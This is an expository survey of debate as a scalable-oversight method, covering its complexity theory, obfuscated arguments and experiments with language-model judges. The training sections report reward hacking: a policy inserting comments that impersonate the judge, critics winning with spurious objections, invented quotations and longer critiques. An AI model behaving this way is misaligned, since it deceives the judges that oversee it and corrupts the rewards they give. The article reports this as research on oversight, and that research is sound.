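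In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems are correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its critiques had no measurable benefit. The judges in those pairings also checked answers less often after receiving a critique, and took the critic's objections on trust instead of verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing whether a critic judges answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge will check what it says, before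 using one.

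## Debate as an extension of reward modelling

A judge who accepts a critic's objections without checking them still relies on an unchecked source, now the critic instead of the model. In debate, the criticised model can reply to the objections.

### The game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example by asking which debater said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. Debaters choose what to argue, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

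The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models that train by debating copies of themselves should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have changed their mind after every statement, but the debate goes on until one side has no reply. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

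All the points and counterpoints about a question form a tree. Ten possible statements at each of six turns would make a million possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate can represent the rest because both debaters choose their statements to win. If the losing debater made the best reply at every turn, any other replies would have failed too. Similarly, a novice who counts the final score of a Go game between two experts has evidence about whose opening was better. The inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a debater who overlooks the winning reply will lose even with the right answer.

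### Why debate reaches PSPACE

With the fast algorithm $H$ again in place of the human judge, each extra turn adds a quantifier, as each extra assistant did in recursive reward modelling:

| Turns | What the judge's check establishes | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | Imitation |
| 1 | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP | Reward modelling with RL |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | Two-turn debate |
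| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

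The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row. Alice chooses the values after each "there exists" and Bob chooses those after each "for all". If the statement is true, Alice can respond to any choices Bob makes so that $H$ accepts. If it is false, Bob can make $H$ reject whatever Alice chooses. The judge runs $H$ once, on the sequence of values they chose.

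Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
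|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge now has to check only whether 15 is prime, and 15 = 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged whichever half contained it. If she had told the truth, every half Bob challenged would have been correct.

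For numbers below $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, the debate takes 60 splits. The judge does 60 additions and tests one number. The debaters have far more to do, because the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$-bit numbers, or about a billion here.

### What has to be easy

In training, the judge's verdict is the reward. People do not have time to judge every debate, so a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, which makes debate a form of reward modelling.

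Debate replaces Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it with the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If the new assumption holds, the reward model can be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data.

Debate still relies on an imperfect judge, and two models are optimising against it. In ordinary reward modelling, a policy that finds a loophole keeps earning reward until somebody notices. In debate, the opponent earns reward by pointing out the loophole, provided the judge understands the objection, but the opponent can also find loopholes of its own.

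### When a debate is too short

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simplified game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts, up to $N$ each, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from what they reveal. If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the opponent can't change the result.

A debate that is slightly too short can be useless. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, and each debater can reveal nine facts. The honest debater reveals nine switches, while the opponent reveals facts about something else. The tenth switch could still be on or off, so the judge knows no more about the answer than at the start.

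Prime counting avoids this because Alice makes claims about whole ranges, which Bob can challenge. With the switches, she could say how many of the first five are on and how many of the last five. Bob would then need at most four challenges to reach a single switch. Much of the power of a short debate comes from such summary claims, and that power depends on the opponent's ability to tell which ones are false.

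### What an honest debater can afford

The PSPACE theorem does not limit the debaters' computation, so an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps, which no real model can carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The number of human judgements is also fixed, however long the computation is. In the paper's example, people would supervise the drafting of a whole legal contract by judging a small, fixed number of its sentences.

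Suppose, for example, that both debaters can carry out a calculation of a million steps but report different results. They compare their working at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on. After 20 comparisons they have found a single step on which they disagree, and a person judges that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their results to human judgements that vary at random, and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

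*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the guarantee assumes the work breaks down into steps a person can judge. The guarantee also assumes that the honest debater can carry out those steps. A dishonest debater may choose an argument that nobody can follow to the end.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with primality testing, an example they credit to Barnes.

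Suppose Alice claims that a 100-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 50-digit primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. To find the false claim, he would have to factor the number. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of choosing the range that contains a factor, and Alice can then divide that range into 100 smaller ones. Bob could explain his test instead, but on other questions his reasons may be no easier to judge than Alice's argument.

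In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides up the problem as before. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false claim. Alice then has to say which of his probabilities is wrong. In the example, Bob can give each of the hundred claims a probability of 99%. That implies one false claim on average, so the argument no longer supports Alice's conclusion. If she also cannot tell which range contains the factor, she cannot expect to gain by disputing any particular estimate.

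The protocol can also make it hard for honest provers to establish true conclusions. If Alice made the same argument about a number that really is prime, Bob could again say 99% for every range and leave the conclusion in doubt. The guarantee therefore assumes that true conclusions have arguments that survive small changes in the probabilities. It is unknown how many important questions have such arguments.

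Rewards that look right in theory may also work badly in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long documents and report misaligned incentives, despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory. Other researchers are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single model proves its answer by responding to the judge's questions. In theory, this approach can be as powerful as debate, because one prover facing random questions can also establish any answer in PSPACE.

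### Experiments up to 2024

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters could see the whole image, and one had to be honest while the other had to lie. Each named a digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

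A judge shown six random pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the six pixels were chosen in debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. An image counted as a win only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

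The debaters in this experiment chose each move with a search program that could consult the judge thousands of times beforehand, and they did not learn. They could not lie about a pixel, so the judge always received true evidence.

Later experiments used text. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a common design in which the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has to answer a question about it without seeing the story. Debaters can quote the story, and the judge knows the quotations are genuine. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

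*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a story the judges could not see, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics, code and logic problems. On these tasks, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly.

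All of this work tested judges rather than policies trained by debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that training models to debate could make their judge more accurate. They again used questions about a hidden story and assigned each debater a side.

### Does the judge give better rewards?

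Elasky and colleagues removed both of these features in their experiments. The judge saw the whole problem, and the critic could agree with the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The critic helped in three of five pairings, compared with a model defending its own answer with no critic present.

The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 score on correct answers and its F1 score on incorrect ones:

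| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

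The last two changes could be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so part of it depended on the judge's instructions.

A judge's benefit from debate depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at checking answers. The judge did not need to be good at the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but gained as much as any judge on code. Every debater was better at checking answers (76–91%) than at producing them (60–74%), but the size of this gap did not predict the result.

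gpt-oss-20B was one of the judges that did not benefit. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the pairings that benefited, verdicts after a single critique matched verdicts after the full debate 94–99% of the time. This is a poor result for debate over many turns, but it covers only the accuracy of verdicts on answers from untrained debaters. Rebuttals might matter more in training, because the critic learns to exploit a judge who hears no reply.

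### Training against a weaker judge

Two groups trained models with debate in 2026 and seem to disagree about the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes both its own experiment and the one by Wells and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In the Wells experiment, the policy's answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

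Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because RL responds to differences between rewards. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject most answers, so that it accepts 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most right answers, but a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, set out to compare debate with *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdict is the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge itself answered about 67% of the problems correctly. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress.

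In the debate version, the policy first acted as Alice and solved a problem, then acted as Bob and criticised the solution in a limited number of words. The judge gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The rewards from both roles were used to train the same network.

With no critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

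With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as they had been at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also did not collapse later, which is more useful because on a task with no answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went to Alice.

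### Keeping the critic in check

The word limit was essential. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The two training studies agree more than their main results suggest, because Wells and colleagues' critic and the unrestricted Bob both learned to beat the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented most of this in one setting, but it also stops an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

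Even with the limit, Bob was not honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whichever instructions he received, because his reward came only from making Alice lose. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems.

Reward also taught Alice to ignore instructions. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she did so at first but ended up about as accurate as usual. This is reassuring about instructions to mislead, but a model that learned to mislead during earlier training may be harder to change.

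The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and brought the policy's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. This suggests that extra turns help when a judge cannot check the claims itself, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

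Two attempts to help the judge without a critic failed. Asking Alice to number her steps made her less accurate, and showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking. Comparisons had, however, helped Motwani and colleagues train story writers.

It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. But they cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues that used best-of-N selection instead of training and found that adding a critic helped, while optimising it added little. Selection among a few dozen samples may be too weak to produce the exploits that a trained critic is needed to catch.

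Another experiment bears on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. He improved only slowly, but when they rewarded him for classifying solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately. So he could recognise the truth but had trouble persuading this judge of it. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

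Mathematics may also make debate look more effective than it would be on other subjects. A calculation can often settle a disputed step, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to resist on questions of value. On the other hand, their judge had to assess Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. Even when Bob found a real flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong, which removes some of the advantage debate is meant to give.

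### People and models as judges

Most of these judges were language models, but the original proposal was for people to judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people across several experimental conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each question offered a true and a false statement, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

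Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers also had language models judge the debates, in this case without giving them any beliefs in advance:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
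| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

Among people who heard from a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy does not. The evidence for this is weaker than the debate group's 16-point rise suggests. That group began below chance, so guessing at random would have raised its accuracy from 41% to 50%. The percentages imply that about 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

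Combining judges' answers helped more: regrouping them and taking a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion between judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 61.3% of the time, but the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

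The models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. To create room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may only be following its instructions.

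### Why the results differ

Debate has worked best when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In the MNIST and hidden-story experiments, every pixel or genuine quotation gave the judge new information, and an honest debater could choose the most revealing ones. When the judge can see everything, a debater can only help it reason better, which is a smaller and less reliable benefit. The hidden-story results are therefore good evidence that debate can reveal facts to a judge, but weaker evidence that it can help a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

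The judge also has to be weak enough to need help but strong enough to use it. In the 2024 Google DeepMind experiments, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with the largest loss for the small Gemma model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends their experiments to mathematics and describes a threshold of judge capability below which debate does not help. Their logic results show that this threshold cannot simply be the ability to solve the task. The judge's ability to check a specific objection seems to matter more.

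How much debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. Suppose a judge believes whatever a single consultant argues. If a coin toss decides which of two answers the consultant defends, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant defends the answer it believes and is right 74% of the time, the judge will be too. A debate that leads to 65% accuracy beats the first baseline but not the second. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's side, as did Carro and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer, so their gains are more impressive than equal gains over an assigned consultant.

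Finally, a single test of a judge can miss what happens in training. In Kenton and colleagues' work, a critic kept the judge from getting worse as the policy learned to exploit it, but did not make the judge much better. The advantage over a judge without a critic appeared only after many training steps.
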